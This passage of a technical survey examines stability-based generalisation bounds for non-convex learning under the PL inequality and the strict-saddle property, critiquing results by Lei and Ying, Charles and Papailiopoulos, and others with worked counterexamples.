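Even for an exact minimiser, this bound falls only like 1/√(μn). It is 0.22 when G = M = 1, μ = 0.01, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05. If also L = 1 and the average minimum loss is at most 1, the new theorem bounds the minimiser's expected excess risk by 0.0016. Since excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it is at most 0.032 with probability at least 95%.

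The new bound also allows training to stop earlier. The older bound requires an optimisation error of order 1/(μn²), which is 10⁻¹⁰ in this example, to reach the rate 1/√(μn). The new bound reaches the better rate 1/(μn) with an optimisation error of order 1/n, or 10⁻⁶.

Charles and Papailiopoulos's uniform stability bound already gives an average gap of order 1/(μn) for Lipschitz losses whose minimisers match, although Lei and Ying describe 1/√(μn) as the best rate that this earlier work can give. Lei and Ying's contribution is to remove the need for the Lipschitz constant G and for matching minimisers, and to make the bound linear in the optimisation error.

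### Which training sets have to satisfy the inequality

Lei and Ying state the PL inequality only on average over training sets:

E[F_S(w) − min F_S] ≤ E‖∇F_S(w)‖²/(2μ) for every w.

For a fixed w, this is much weaker than requiring the PL inequality on every training set. But the proof applies it at ŵ′, which depends on n − 1 of the examples in S, and the appendix allows w to depend on S.

It is not enough for the averaged inequality to hold for each fixed w. Suppose each example has either the loss ½w² or the loss 0, with equal probability. For fixed w, the averaged inequality holds with μ = ½ + 1/(2n). Since L = 1, the condition L ≤ nμ/4 holds for n ≥ 7, and the smallest empirical risk is always zero. If this were enough, the theorem would imply that any algorithm with zero optimisation error has zero population risk. But with probability 2⁻ⁿ every example in S has the loss 0, and gradient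 descent stays where it started, say at w = 1, where the population risk is ¼.

If w may depend on S in any way, the averaged inequality is no weaker than the ordinary one. If the ordinary inequality failed with positive probability, one could choose a violating point for each training set where it fails and a minimiser for each of the others, and the averaged inequality would fail too. So the same μ must work for almost every training set. In the example, a training set with just one loss of ½w² has F_S = w²/(2n) and μ = 1/n. Then nμ = L for every n, so the condition L ≤ nμ/4 never holds, although the learning problem is trivial.

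If the loss is bounded by M, we can avoid this problem by using the μ of typical training sets and handling the badly conditioned ones separately. This adds to the bound a small multiple of M times the probability of drawing a badly conditioned set. In the example, that probability falls exponentially with n.

### How many gradients the algorithms need

The theorem holds for any algorithm, so known convergence rates again give bounds on the excess risk. The table shows how many single-example gradients are needed to reach an excess risk of order 1/(μn), according to Lei and Ying, without constant factors. The last column is for L = 1, μ = 0.01 and a million examples, so one pass takes a million gradients.

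| Algorithm | Gradients needed | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | n/μ² | 10,000 |
| SGD, if F_S satisfies the restricted secant inequality | n/μ | 100 |
| SVRG and SCSG | (n + n^(2/3)/μ) log n | 28 |
| SARAH and SpiderBoost | (n + 1/μ²) log n | 14 |
| SNVRG | (n + √n/μ) log⁴ n | 40,000 |
| Coordinate descent | d log(n)/μ steps on one coordinate | 1,400 |

The algorithms from SVRG to SNVRG all reduce the variance of the stochastic gradient. SCSG works like SVRG but computes the snapshot gradient on a large random batch instead of the full dataset. SARAH and SpiderBoost update their estimate at each step by adding the change in the gradient since the previous step. Lei and Ying argue that variance reduction makes the test error fall faster, as well as the training error. Ignoring logarithms, SNVRG has the lowest count of these methods when μ is below 1/√n. But log⁴ n is about 36,000 for a million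 examples, so counts that ignore logarithms are a poor guide to which method is faster in practice.

In the same example, the bound now reaches the rate 1/(μn) after 10,000 passes of SGD, compared with about κn² steps, or 100 million passes, for the bound of Charles and Papailiopoulos.

The count for SGD omits a large constant, however, because the step sizes, (2t + 1)/(2μ(t + 1)²), start far above the stable range. On a quadratic loss with κ = 100, the first fifty steps multiply the error along the steepest direction by more than 10²⁰. Lei and Ying show that once the steps are at most μ/L², the expected empirical risk never exceeds the larger of its value at that point and twice the average minimum. Capping the early steps at μ/L² would therefore remove the problem.

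If the model can fit every training set exactly, then E[min F_S] = 0 and only the optimisation error remains in the bound. SGD with the constant step size μ/L² then multiplies the expected empirical risk by at most 1 − 1/κ² per step. In the example, with the corrected factor and an initial risk of 1, the bound on the population risk falls to 10⁻⁶ after about 190,000 steps, when SGD has used less than a fifth of the million examples.

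### Full-batch gradient descent

Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, use the same inequality ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Lf for full gradient descent. They start from the average squared distance between the two trained models, s = E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖². Smoothness, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the bound on the gradient together give

|E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))]| ≤ 2√(2L·E[F_S(A(S))]·s) + 2Ls.

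The empirical risk of the trained model again replaces G². To bound s, they follow the two runs step by step, as Hardt and colleagues did, but keep the actual gradient sizes along the path.

For non-convex losses and steps of at most c/(Lt) with c < 1, their bound on the gap is of order T^c √(log T)/n times the initial risk. For SGD with steps c/(Lt), Hardt and colleagues get a smaller exponent of T, c/(1 + c), because SGD has a burn-in period that full gradient descent lacks.

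For convex losses, gradient descent with the constant step size 1/(2L) reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n in √n steps, whereas SGD takes n steps to reach the same order. But each step of gradient descent uses n gradients, so its total computation is √n times that of SGD. Nikolakakis and colleagues point out that one can compute the gradients within a step in parallel. If F_S is strongly convex, gradient descent reaches an excess risk of order √(log n)/n in (κ + 1)log(n)/2 steps, or about 700 steps for κ = 100 and a million examples.

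Their result for PL objectives covers any symmetric algorithm. Let ε be the optimisation error, m the average minimum of the empirical risk as before, and c the average of F_S(ŵ) + F(ŵ). The excess risk is at most

8L√(c(ε + m))/(μn) + 8√(2Lεm/μ) + 16cL²/(μn)² + 45Lε/μ.

This bound needs no condition such as L ≤ nμ/4, but c contains F(ŵ), the population risk of the exact minimiser, which is what one would like to bound. The proof uses quadratic growth to bound the distance between ŵ and ŵ′, but quadratic growth controls only the distance from ŵ′ to the nearest minimiser of F_S, which need not be ŵ. The result therefore also needs the matching assumption of Charles and Papailiopoulos, which Nikolakakis and colleagues do not state.

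### Preconditioned SGD

Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, study SGD with steps of the form

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ P∇f(wₜ; zᵢ),

where the preconditioner P is a fixed matrix that rescales the gradient, as Adam and similar optimisers do approximately. Most of their analysis follows two runs over several passes and needs strongly convex losses. For PL objectives, they turn to the approach of Charles and Papailiopoulos and bound the excess risk of any algorithm in terms of its optimisation error.

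In this bound, the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, L and μ are measured relative to H, and the matrix Σ bounds the covariance of the single-example gradients. The excess risk is at most 2L/μ times the optimisation error, plus terms of order tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(μn) and 1/n². The effective dimension tr(H⁻¹Σ) can be far smaller than the number of parameters if the gradient noise is concentrated in a few directions. The factor 2L/μ matches the corrected factor in Lei and Ying's theorem.

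Vary and colleagues state the matching assumption explicitly, and their proof also uses n ≥ 4L/μ. Σ must also bound the covariance at every w. The squared loss with random inputs violates this on the whole space, because the covariance of (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x grows with w. Their bound does not depend on P once the algorithm has converged, but this independence relies partly on the matching assumption, since P can affect which minimum SGD reaches.

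The next table compares what each result says about an exact minimiser.

| Result | Bound | Further conditions | Minimisers have to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and Papailiopoulos | 2G²/(μn), uniform stability | Lipschitz losses | yes |
| Lei and Ying, Lipschitz losses | 2G²/(μn), excess risk | none | no |
| Lei and Ying, smooth losses | 16Lm/(μn), excess risk | n ≥ 4κ | no |
| Nikolakakis and colleagues | 8L√(cm)/(μn) + 16cL²/(μn)², excess risk | c contains F(ŵ) | yes, but not stated |
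| Vary and colleagues | order tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(μn), excess risk | n ≥ 4κ, bounded gradient covariance | yes |

### When the condition L ≤ nμ/4 can hold

Lei and Ying call the condition mild and interpret κ as a measure of the problem's complexity. Nikolakakis and colleagues note that when F_S is strongly convex, leaving out one example lowers the strong convexity constant by at most L/n. If L ≤ nμ/4, then no single example accounts for more than a quarter of the curvature in any direction.

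This is a problem for models that can fit any n labels, because in such a model each example constrains some direction that no other example does. The following argument, which is not in any of the three papers, shows that the condition always fails for these models.

Take least squares with n linearly independent inputs, so that some w fits every example and min F_S = 0. For any i, there is also a w that fits the other n − 1 examples exactly and is off by 1 on example i. At that point F_S(w) = 1/(2n), and the gradient is xᵢ/n or its negative. The PL inequality becomes

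½‖xᵢ‖²/n² ≥ μ/(2n), and so nμ ≤ ‖xᵢ‖².

Since i was arbitrary, nμ is at most the smallest squared input length, and the smoothness constant L is at least the largest squared input length. So nμ ≤ L, but the theorem requires nμ ≥ 4L.

For inputs with d independent features of variance 1, the squared length is about d, and random matrix theory gives nμ ≈ (√n − √d)² for large n and d. The ratio L/(nμ) has to be at most 0.25. With d = 1,000, its values are as follows.

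| Examples n | L/(nμ) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 12 |
| 1,000 | unbounded |
| 4,000 | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 |

The condition holds for typical training sets once there are about nine times as many examples as parameters. With fewer examples than parameters, the ratio approaches 1 as the model grows, but it never falls below 1.

The argument does not depend on linearity. Let the losses be L-smooth and non-negative, suppose the model can fit all of S, and let w fit every example except zᵢ. Then F_S(w) = f(w; zᵢ)/n, and ‖∇F_S(w)‖² = ‖∇f(w; zᵢ)‖²/n² ≤ 2L f(w; zᵢ)/n². The PL inequality then gives nμ ≤ L again. Quadratic growth leads to the same conclusion, so Lei and Ying's separate theorem for interpolating models under quadratic growth, which also assumes L ≤ nμ/4, has the same limitation.

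For a neural network, such a w exists whenever the network fits all n examples at some point w₀ where the gradients of its n outputs are linearly independent. By the implicit function theorem, one can then change one output slightly while keeping the others fixed. The gradients are linearly independent exactly when the tangent kernel K has no zero eigenvalue. Liu, Zhu and Belkin used the same property to show that wide networks satisfy the PL* condition near their starting point. So the property that gives a wide network a PL inequality for the squared loss also rules out L ≤ nμ/4.

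Using local constants does not help either. Lei and Ying remark that μ and L in the proof can be replaced by their values at ŵ′, the minimiser for the neighbouring training set S′, where μ may be larger. But ŵ′ fits every example in S′, and so every example in S except possibly zᵢ. If it does not fit zᵢ, the local PL constant is ‖∇f(ŵ′; zᵢ)‖²/(2n f(ŵ′; zᵢ)) and the local value of L is ‖∇f(ŵ′; zᵢ)‖²/(2f(ŵ′; zᵢ)), so nμ = L. With m = 0, the central inequality of the proof, R − m ≤ (2L/(μn))(R + m), then becomes R ≤ 2R, which holds for every R ≥ 0 and so does not bound R.

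In the remaining case, ŵ′ always fits zᵢ as well, so a model that fits the training data also fits all new data. Nikolakakis and colleagues point out that if m = 0 and L ≤ nμ/4, the theorem's inequality R ≤ 3m implies that the exact minimiser has zero population risk, and they call this situation trivial. Their own bound has the same problem. For m = 0 and no optimisation error, it reduces to R ≤ 16(κ/n)²R, which implies R = 0 if n > 4κ and gives no information otherwise.

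Such data do exist. If the labels are an exact linear function of d features and n is much larger than d, the first d independent examples already determine the right w. The theorem then still bounds the risk of a model that fits the data only approximately. Since ŵ has zero population risk, its gradient is zero too, and smoothness with quadratic growth gives

E[F(A(S))] ≤ κ·E[F_S(A(S))],

which is half the general bound. This is a useful guarantee about when to stop training, but it concerns noiseless data and a model with fewer parameters than examples.

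The interpolation result does not apply to highly expressive models such as deep networks, which can fit even random labels, although Lei and Ying present it as an insight into them. Sharper constants would not change this. In least squares with more parameters than examples, one can add to ŵ any vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. The new point has the same empirical risk, and the PL constant is unchanged, but its population risk can be arbitrarily large. A bound that depends on the algorithm only through its optimisation error would have to hold for all of these points.

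## Which minimum the algorithm reaches

Under the PL inequality every stationary point of the empirical risk is a global minimum, but there can be infinitely many of them. Two training runs on almost identical data can both reach a global minimum and still return very different parameters. Charles and Papailiopoulos assume that this does not happen, an assumption Lei and Ying do not need.

Boumal and colleagues show that if the empirical risk has derivatives of all orders and satisfies the PL inequality everywhere, its minima form one connected surface. This can fail if we assume only that every stationary point is a global minimum. The smooth function (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)² has this property, yet it has two isolated minima, at (−1, 0) and (1, 2). So when a smooth PL objective has more than one minimiser, the two runs may stop arbitrarily far apart on the same unbounded surface.

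### The matching assumption

As before, S and S′ differ in one example, ŵ is the minimiser of F_S nearest to the trained model A(S), and ŵ′ is the minimiser of F_S′ nearest to A(S′). Assumption 1 of Charles and Papailiopoulos is that ŵ is also the minimiser of F_S nearest to ŵ′.

Their proof of uniform stability needs this because the PL inequality bounds only the distance from ŵ′ to the nearest minimiser of F_S. Call that minimiser u. Then ‖u − ŵ′‖ ≤ 2G/(μn), but

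‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ ≤ ‖ŵ − u‖ + ‖u − ŵ′‖,

and the PL inequality puts no limit on ‖ŵ − u‖, because ŵ and u both minimise F_S. Assumption 1 sets this distance to zero.

Charles and Papailiopoulos call the assumption "extremely strict" in their 2017 preprint and "relatively strict" in the version published in 2018. In both, they acknowledge that it generally fails when the empirical risk has infinitely many minima. One remedy they suggest is an algorithm that picks a particular kind of minimiser, for example by adding a penalty, so that the choices for S and S′ match. They leave open how to do this for general non-convex losses.

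### Least squares with more parameters than examples

Suppose the training inputs are linearly independent and the number of parameters d is at least n + 2. The average squared loss is then a PL objective, and, as noted earlier, moving a minimiser perpendicular to all the inputs gives another minimiser. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to every input in S and S′.

A rule could return the shortest minimiser for S, and the shortest minimiser plus 10v for S′. Both models minimise their empirical risks exactly. On a test example with input v and label 0, the first has a loss of 0 and the second 50, however large n is.

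Gradient descent from w = 0 doesn't jump like this, because each step is a combination of training inputs. It never moves along v, and it converges to the shortest minimiser. Assumption 1 can still fail. Let S consist of the single input (1, 0) with label 1, and S′ of the single input (0, 1) with label 1. Gradient descent from zero returns (1, 0) on S and (0, 1) on S′. The minimisers of F_S form the line w₁ = 1, and the point on it nearest to (0, 1) is (1, 1), not (1, 0).

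A different algorithm would not help. Suppose that the n − 1 shared inputs and the two that differ are all linearly independent. The shortest vector from any point to the minimisers of F_S is a linear combination of the inputs in S, so under Assumption 1 ŵ − ŵ′ is such a combination. By the same argument with S and S′ exchanged, it is also a linear combination of the inputs in S′, so by linear independence it can contain only the shared inputs. But both models fit every shared example, so ŵ − ŵ′ is also perpendicular to every shared input and must therefore be zero.

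Assumption 1 therefore holds here only if the two runs end at the same model, which must fit both the original example and its replacement. If the same input can occur with two different labels, no algorithm can do this for every pair of training sets.

### The pointwise bound

Charles and Papailiopoulos do not use Assumption 1 for pointwise hypothesis stability. Their bound allows minimisers of F_S∖i, the empirical risk without zᵢ, to have different losses on zᵢ. By the earlier calculation, each minimiser's loss on zᵢ is within G²/(μ(n − 1)) of ŵ's, so any two of these losses differ by at most twice that.

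In least squares with linearly independent inputs, these minimisers can give zᵢ any loss, because w can still move along the part of xᵢ perpendicular to the other inputs. The bound still holds, because μ is so small for such data that the bound exceeds any possible loss.

### Averaging over the replaced example

Lei and Ying avoid the matching assumption by averaging over which example is replaced. For a single i, the difference between the losses of ŵ′ and ŵ on zᵢ depends on which minimiser ŵ is, since one minimiser may fit z₁ better and z₂ worse than another. But the losses of ŵ on all n training examples add up to n·min F_S whichever minimiser ŵ is, so ŵ drops out of their formula for the expected gap, n·E[F_S(ŵ′) − min F_S]. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz use the same averaging step in their proof for strict-saddle objectives.

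Lei and Ying's theorem holds for any algorithm, including one that always returns the minimiser of F_S with the highest population risk. It therefore also bounds the expected risk of the worst minimiser when n ≥ 4κ. But the bound is an average over training sets, and it doesn't limit how much the loss on a particular test example can change.

### Comparing all the minimisers of one risk

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen compare minimisers of the same empirical risk with each other. Their method also works for Lipschitz losses, where it gives a bound for every test example.

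Let p and q both minimise F_S, with zero gradient there, and let z be any example. Replace zᵢ by z. At p, the gradient of the new empirical risk is (1/n)[∇f(p; z) − ∇f(p; zᵢ)], which has length at most 2G/n. By the PL inequality for the new training set, p is within 2G²/(μn²) of the new minimum, and so is q. The new risks of p and q therefore differ by at most this amount. Since F_S is the same at p and q, multiplying by n gives

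|[f(p; z) − f(q; z)] − [f(p; zᵢ) − f(q; zᵢ)]| ≤ 2G²/(μn).

This holds for every i. Averaged over i, the second bracket becomes F_S(p) − F_S(q), which is zero. Hence

|f(p; z) − f(q; z)| ≤ 2G²/(μn).

All the minimisers of F_S give almost the same loss on every example, however far apart they are.

Assumption 1 is therefore unnecessary for uniform stability. Let u again be the minimiser of F_S nearest to ŵ′. The losses of ŵ′ and u on any example differ by at most 2G²/(μn), because they are close together. The losses of u and ŵ also differ by at most the same amount, because both minimise F_S. The uniform stability of any exact minimiser is then at most 4G²/(μn), twice the bound under Assumption 1. An optimisation error of ε adds 2G√(2ε/μ), as before.

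This agrees with the least-squares example, where the loss changed by 50, because 4G²/(μn) also exceeds any possible loss there. The instability comes with a PL constant that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen themselves treat smooth, non-negative losses and also average over z. For any two minimisers p and q of F_S they obtain

F(p) − F(q) ≤ (2L/(μn))(F(p) + min F_S).

It is then enough to bound the population risk of one minimiser, and they choose one whose distance from the best model w⋆ is as close as they like to the distance from w⋆ to the set of minimisers. By the error bound, the distance to the set is at most ‖∇F_S(w⋆)‖/μ. Since w⋆ does not depend on the sample, ∇F_S(w⋆) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and standard concentration inequalities show that it is small. No step requires the choice of minimiser to be stable. With high probability,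 their bound holds for all the minimisers at once. It needs n ≥ 4κ, as Lei and Ying's does, so it also does not apply to models that can fit any labels.

### Large changes in the parameters and gradients

The parameters can jump even when μ is large and the losses barely change. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen construct an example in which each data point z is 0 or 1. A model consists of a point x in the plane and an angle θ, and its loss is

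½‖x − zφ(θ)‖², with φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ).

If a fraction a of the training examples are ones, the empirical risk is

F_S(x, θ) = ½‖x − aφ(θ)‖² + ½a(1 − a).

The loss is smallest wherever x = aφ(θ). Each angle θ has one such x, and for a > 0 the minimisers form one turn of a helix. The PL inequality holds with μ = 1 for every training set.

Suppose a rule picks θ = 0 if the first example is 0 and θ = π if it is 1. Let S consist of n zeros, and let S′ be S with the first example changed to 1. The models the rule picks for S and S′ are more than 3 apart for every n. But any minimiser has a loss of ½(a − z)² on the example z, whatever its angle, so replacing one example changes this loss by at most 1/n.

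The gradients are not stable. On the example z = 1, the gradient of the loss changes from (−1, 0, 0) to (1 − 1/n, 0, 0), a difference of almost 2. Some analyses of non-convex learning use the stability of gradients instead of losses, because an algorithm may guarantee only a small empirical gradient, and one then wants to know whether the population gradient is small too. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) uses this notion of stability. As Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen point out, its Lemma 1 would bound the change in the gradient by 100/n for this example, which is false for every n ≥ 51.

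The counterexample relies on an artificial rule for choosing θ. Gradient descent started at x = 0 would not show the instability. The slope in θ is proportional to the component of x perpendicular to φ(θ), which is zero at the start and stays zero as x moves along φ(θ), so θ never changes. The two models therefore end at most 1/n apart.

### Minimisers on the boundary

The comparison of p and q, like the proof of Charles and Papailiopoulos, requires the gradient to be zero at a minimiser. This can fail on the boundary of a bounded parameter set, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a second example to show how serious the consequences can be.

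Let d = 2n, and let each example be an index j drawn uniformly from 1 to d. The parameters are a number u between 0 and 1 and numbers v₁, …, v_d between −1 and 1, and the loss is

1 − u + (1 − v_j)²/4.

The slope in u is −1 everywhere, so the squared gradient norm is at least 1. The loss is never more than 2, so the PL inequality holds with μ = ¼ for every training set. But it holds only because the slope in u is nonzero even at the minimum, where the constraint u ≤ 1 prevents any further decrease.

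To reach zero empirical risk, an algorithm has to set u = 1 and v_j = 1 for every index in the training set. It may set the other v_j to −1, which gives a loss of 1 on every index outside the training set. At least half of the indices are missing from any training set, so the population risk is then at least ½ for every n, while the smallest possible population risk is zero. This contradicts Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper, which implies that the excess risk tends to zero here.

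Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen correct the condition by removing the part of the gradient that would only move the iterate past the boundary. The PL constant in the example is then at most 1/(2n) for any training set in which some index occurs exactly once, so the bound becomes vacuous.

Quadratic growth also applies on the boundary, because it does not involve the gradient. For G-Lipschitz losses, each minimiser of F_S is again within 4G/(μn) of the minimisers of a neighbouring risk, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that the neighbouring risk at that minimiser exceeds its minimum by at most 8G²/(μn²). Substituting these bounds into the comparison of p and q gives a uniform stability of at most 12G²/(μn) for any exact minimiser. In the example with the indices, the quadratic growth constant is again only of order 1/n.

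### Valleys of different depth

Without the PL inequality, two runs can stop at local minima with different empirical risks. Then neither averaging nor comparing minimisers helps, because both arguments rely on all the end points having the same empirical risk.

Charles and Papailiopoulos give an example with a single parameter w, in which the model predicts w²x² + wx for an input x. The loss is

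f(w; (x, y)) = (w²x² + wx − y)².

Half of the shared training examples are (−1, 1) and the other half are (−½, 1). Their average loss g has a minimum at w ≈ −0.70, where g ≈ 0.16, and a higher one at w ≈ 1.69, where g ≈ 0.65. The local maximum between them is at w ≈ 0.598.

The remaining example has label 0, and its loss has a hilltop at 0.598 − ε in S and at 0.598 + ε in S′, for some small ε. If gradient descent starts at 0.598, the gradients of the shared examples cancel, so the remaining example determines the direction of the first step, which is to the right on S and to the left on S′. The two runs then descend into different valleys. On the example (−½, 1), the loss is about 0.28 in the left valley and 1.28 in the right one. Charles and Papailiopoulos conclude that, for every n, replacing one training example can change the loss of gradient descent's output on some example by at least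 ½.

SGD behaves differently because it uses one example at a time, so the gradients of different examples do not cancel. At the starting point, the slope is about −0.49 for (−1, 1) and 0.49 for (−½, 1), and a first step of size 1 takes w to about 1.08 or 0.11. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same shared example first and reach the same point. From there, both kinds of shared example push w towards the same valley, so the runs end within a distance of order 1/n of each other. With probability 1/n, SGD draws the differing example first, and the runs may separate. The expected difference in loss is therefore of order 1/n.

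This example requires gradient descent to start between the hilltops of F_S and F_S′, which are only about ε/(2n) apart. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the gap is 0.00005. If the starting point were drawn at random from a fixed interval around the hill, the probability of separation would also fall like 1/n, and gradient descent would be about as stable as SGD on this pair of training sets.

Charles and Papailiopoulos allow gradient descent any step size up to 1, but the curvature of g is about 6.6 at the bottom of the left valley and 5.5 at the bottom of the right one, so gradient descent can settle in both only if the step size is below about 0.3. SGD with a constant step size of 1 diverges. Three draws of (−1, 1) in a row take w from 0.598 to 1.08, then to 3.2 and then to about −63. The step size therefore has to fall after the first step, which the preprint's proof allows.

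Stability is also weak evidence here of how good the model is. SGD ends in the shallower valley about half the time, where the empirical risk is roughly four times that of the deeper one. The two SGD runs agree because they use the same random indices.

The average loss g has two valleys of different depth, so it violates the PL inequality. It still satisfies quadratic growth, with a constant of about 0.17, so replacing one example moves its lowest point only by a distance of order 1/n. An algorithm that always found the lowest point would be stable on these training sets.

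## Strict-saddle objectives: why the empirical minimiser is stable

The PL inequality excludes saddles and local maxima, but many learning problems have them because of a symmetry. Suppose a model describes its data through ten interchangeable components, each with an arbitrary sign. Reordering the components or flipping a sign gives an equally good model, so there are 10! × 2¹⁰ best solutions, about 3.7 billion. The average of two of them is usually not a solution, so no convex objective can have exactly these points as its minima. There are usually saddles between the minima.

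Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) studied a problem of this kind, tensor decomposition, in *Escaping From Saddle Points*. They asked which saddles a gradient method can leave and named the relevant condition the strict-saddle property. Under this condition, they proved that SGD with added noise gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) showed in *Fast Rates for Empirical Risk Minimization of Strict Saddle Problems* that a version of the same property also makes the exact minimiser of the empirical risk stable.

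### The definition

The functions x² − y² and x³ − y³ both have a saddle at the origin. The first has curvature −2 along the y axis, so its Hessian at the origin shows a direction in which the function falls. The Hessian of x³ − y³ is zero there and does not show one. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *When Are Nonconvex Problems Not Scary?*, use this pair to illustrate the distinction and call saddles like the first "ridable". Ge and colleagues call them strict.

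Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz require every saddle to be strict by a definite margin. The empirical risk F_S is (α, γ, τ)-strict saddle if every local minimum is a global minimum and every point w is at least one of the following:

- steep: ‖∇F_S(w)‖ ≥ τ;
- downward-curving: the Hessian of F_S at w has an eigenvalue of at most −γ;
- in a basin: w lies within some distance ν of a local minimum, and F_S is α-strongly convex in the ball of radius 2ν around that minimum.

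The constants α, γ and τ are positive. Ge and colleagues also have a fourth parameter, which fixes the size of the basins, and they allow local minima of different depths. Sun and colleagues keep the fourth parameter and require all local minima to be global. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz keep that requirement but drop the fourth parameter, because their proof does not use the size of the basins.

The next table compares the strict-saddle property with the PL inequality for smooth objectives that are not constant.

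| May the objective have ... | PL inequality | Strict-saddle property |
|---|---|---|
| saddles or hilltops? | no | yes, if they curve downward by at least γ |
| several separate minima? | no | yes, if they are equally deep |
| a curve or surface of minima? | yes | no |
| a finite G on the whole space? | no | yes |

The PL column lists facts from earlier sections, including the result of Boumal and colleagues that the minima of a smooth PL function are connected. The minima of a strict-saddle function are isolated, because each lies in a strongly convex basin that contains no other. Least squares with more parameters than examples is therefore PL but not strict-saddle.

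The last row of the table matters for stability proofs that use G. Far from its minima, a strict-saddle function only needs a gradient norm of at least τ, whereas the gradient norm of a PL function must grow with the loss.

The two conditions also overlap. The function x² + 3sin²x, the earlier example of a non-convex PL function, is strict saddle with α = 5 and τ = 1.5. Its curvature is at least 5 within about 0.52 of the minimum at zero, and its slope has magnitude at least 1.5 everywhere more than half that distance from zero.

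### The leave-one-out minimiser lands in a basin

Suppose the loss on every example is G-Lipschitz and its Hessian has eigenvalues between −L and L. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz measure stability by leaving out an example instead of replacing it. Let F_S∖i be the empirical risk without zᵢ, v a minimiser of F_S∖i, and ŵ a minimiser of F_S. The stability is the average of f(v; zᵢ) − f(ŵ; zᵢ) over i and S.

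The proof first locates v on the landscape of F_S. The gradients of the n − 1 remaining examples add up to zero at v, so

‖∇F_S(v)‖ = (1/n)‖∇f(v; zᵢ)‖ ≤ G/n.

Since v is a minimum of F_S∖i, the Hessians of the remaining examples add up to a matrix with no negative eigenvalue. Putting zᵢ back can lower the smallest eigenvalue of the average by at most L/n. If

n > max(G/τ, L/γ),

then v is neither steep nor downward-curving for F_S, and it must lie in a basin.

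From here the argument is the strongly convex one. Let w̄ be the minimum of the basin and D its distance from v. Strong convexity gives F_S(v) − F_S(w̄) ≥ (α/2)D². In the other direction, v does at least as well as w̄ on the n − 1 remaining examples together, so only zᵢ can make F_S(v) larger than F_S(w̄):

(α/2)D² ≤ F_S(v) − F_S(w̄) ≤ (1/n)[f(v; zᵢ) − f(w̄; zᵢ)] ≤ GD/n.

Hence D ≤ 2G/(αn), and

f(v; zᵢ) − f(w̄; zᵢ) ≤ 2G²/(αn).

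If w̄ is the minimiser ŵ that the algorithm returns, this is the stability bound of the theorem. It has the same form as the bound for strongly convex objectives, with the curvature of the basins in place of the strong convexity constant, and the number of parameters does not appear in it. The model v was trained without zᵢ, so the average of f(v; zᵢ) is the expected population risk after training on n − 1 examples. The average of f(ŵ; zᵢ) over i is the minimum of F_S, whose expectation is at most the smallest population risk. The bound therefore also applies to the excess risk, and max(G/τ, L/γ, 2G²/(αε)) examples, give or take one, are enough for an excess risk of ε.

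The constants γ and τ affect only the number of examples needed for the bound to hold. Beyond that number, the bound does not depend on the hills and saddles, so α can give a much better bound than the PL constant of the same function. For x² + 3sin²x, using α = 5 instead of the best μ, about 0.175, makes the bound for an exact minimiser about 29 times smaller.

### Why the minima have to be equally deep

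The proof compares v with w̄, the minimum of whichever basin v falls into, but the algorithm may have returned a different minimum ŵ. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz argue that one may assume ŵ = w̄, because all local minima have the same empirical risk and stability is an average. This step needs more care than they give it. Averaging does make the choice of ŵ irrelevant, as in Lei and Ying's proof, but w̄ can be a different minimum for each i, and the stability involves only the loss of w̄ on zᵢ, the one example not used to compute v.

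The empirical minimiser can be unstable even when F_S is strict saddle, as in the earlier two-valley example. Let half of the n training examples have the loss (w² − 1)² + w and the other half (w² − 1)² − w. The tilts cancel, so F_S = (w² − 1)², which is strict saddle with equally deep minima at −1 and 1. Leaving out an example with the loss (w² − 1)² + w tilts the remaining average slightly the other way and moves its lowest point close to 1. Leaving out an example of the other kind moves the lowest point close to −1. In both cases the missing example has a loss of about 1 at the new minimiser, whereas the average training loss of ŵ is 0. The stability is therefore about 1 for every n.

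Here F_S∖i does not satisfy the definition, since its two minima differ in depth by about 2/(n − 1). If it does satisfy the definition, with the same constants, the theorem holds. To see this, return to the identity that gave pointwise hypothesis stability under the PL inequality:

f(v; zᵢ) − f(ŵ; zᵢ) = n[F_S(v) − F_S(ŵ)] + (n − 1)[F_S∖i(ŵ) − F_S∖i(v)].

Inside a basin, strong convexity implies the PL inequality with μ = α, so a point there with gradient norm q is at most q²/(2α) above the minimum of the basin. That minimum is global by assumption. The point v lies in a basin of F_S and has a gradient of at most G/n, so the first bracket is at most G²/(2αn²). In the same way, ŵ lies in a basin of F_S∖i once n − 1 > max(G/τ, L/γ), and the other bracket is at most G²/(2α(n − 1)²). Together,

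f(v; zᵢ) − f(ŵ; zᵢ) ≤ G²/(2αn) + G²/(2α(n − 1)),

which is below the published 2G²/(αn) for every n ≥ 2.

If the basin that contains v has a minimum higher than the global one by h, the first bracket in the identity can grow by h, which the factor n turns into nh. A difference in depth of order 1/n between the minima is therefore enough to spoil the bound.

The minima must therefore be equally deep on neighbouring training sets as well as on the given one. If each example in the two-valley problem is tilted up or down with probability ½, the average tilt is typically about 0.8/√n in size. The minimiser of F_S lies in the valley that the tilt favours, but the population risk is the same in both valleys, so the generalisation gap is about 0.8/√n on average, which is the slow rate. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz remark that for a target accuracy ε it is enough if all local minima are within ε/2 of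 the lowest one. In this problem the depths typically differ by 1.6/√n, so meeting this relaxed condition takes about 10/ε² examples, and the fast rate is still lost.

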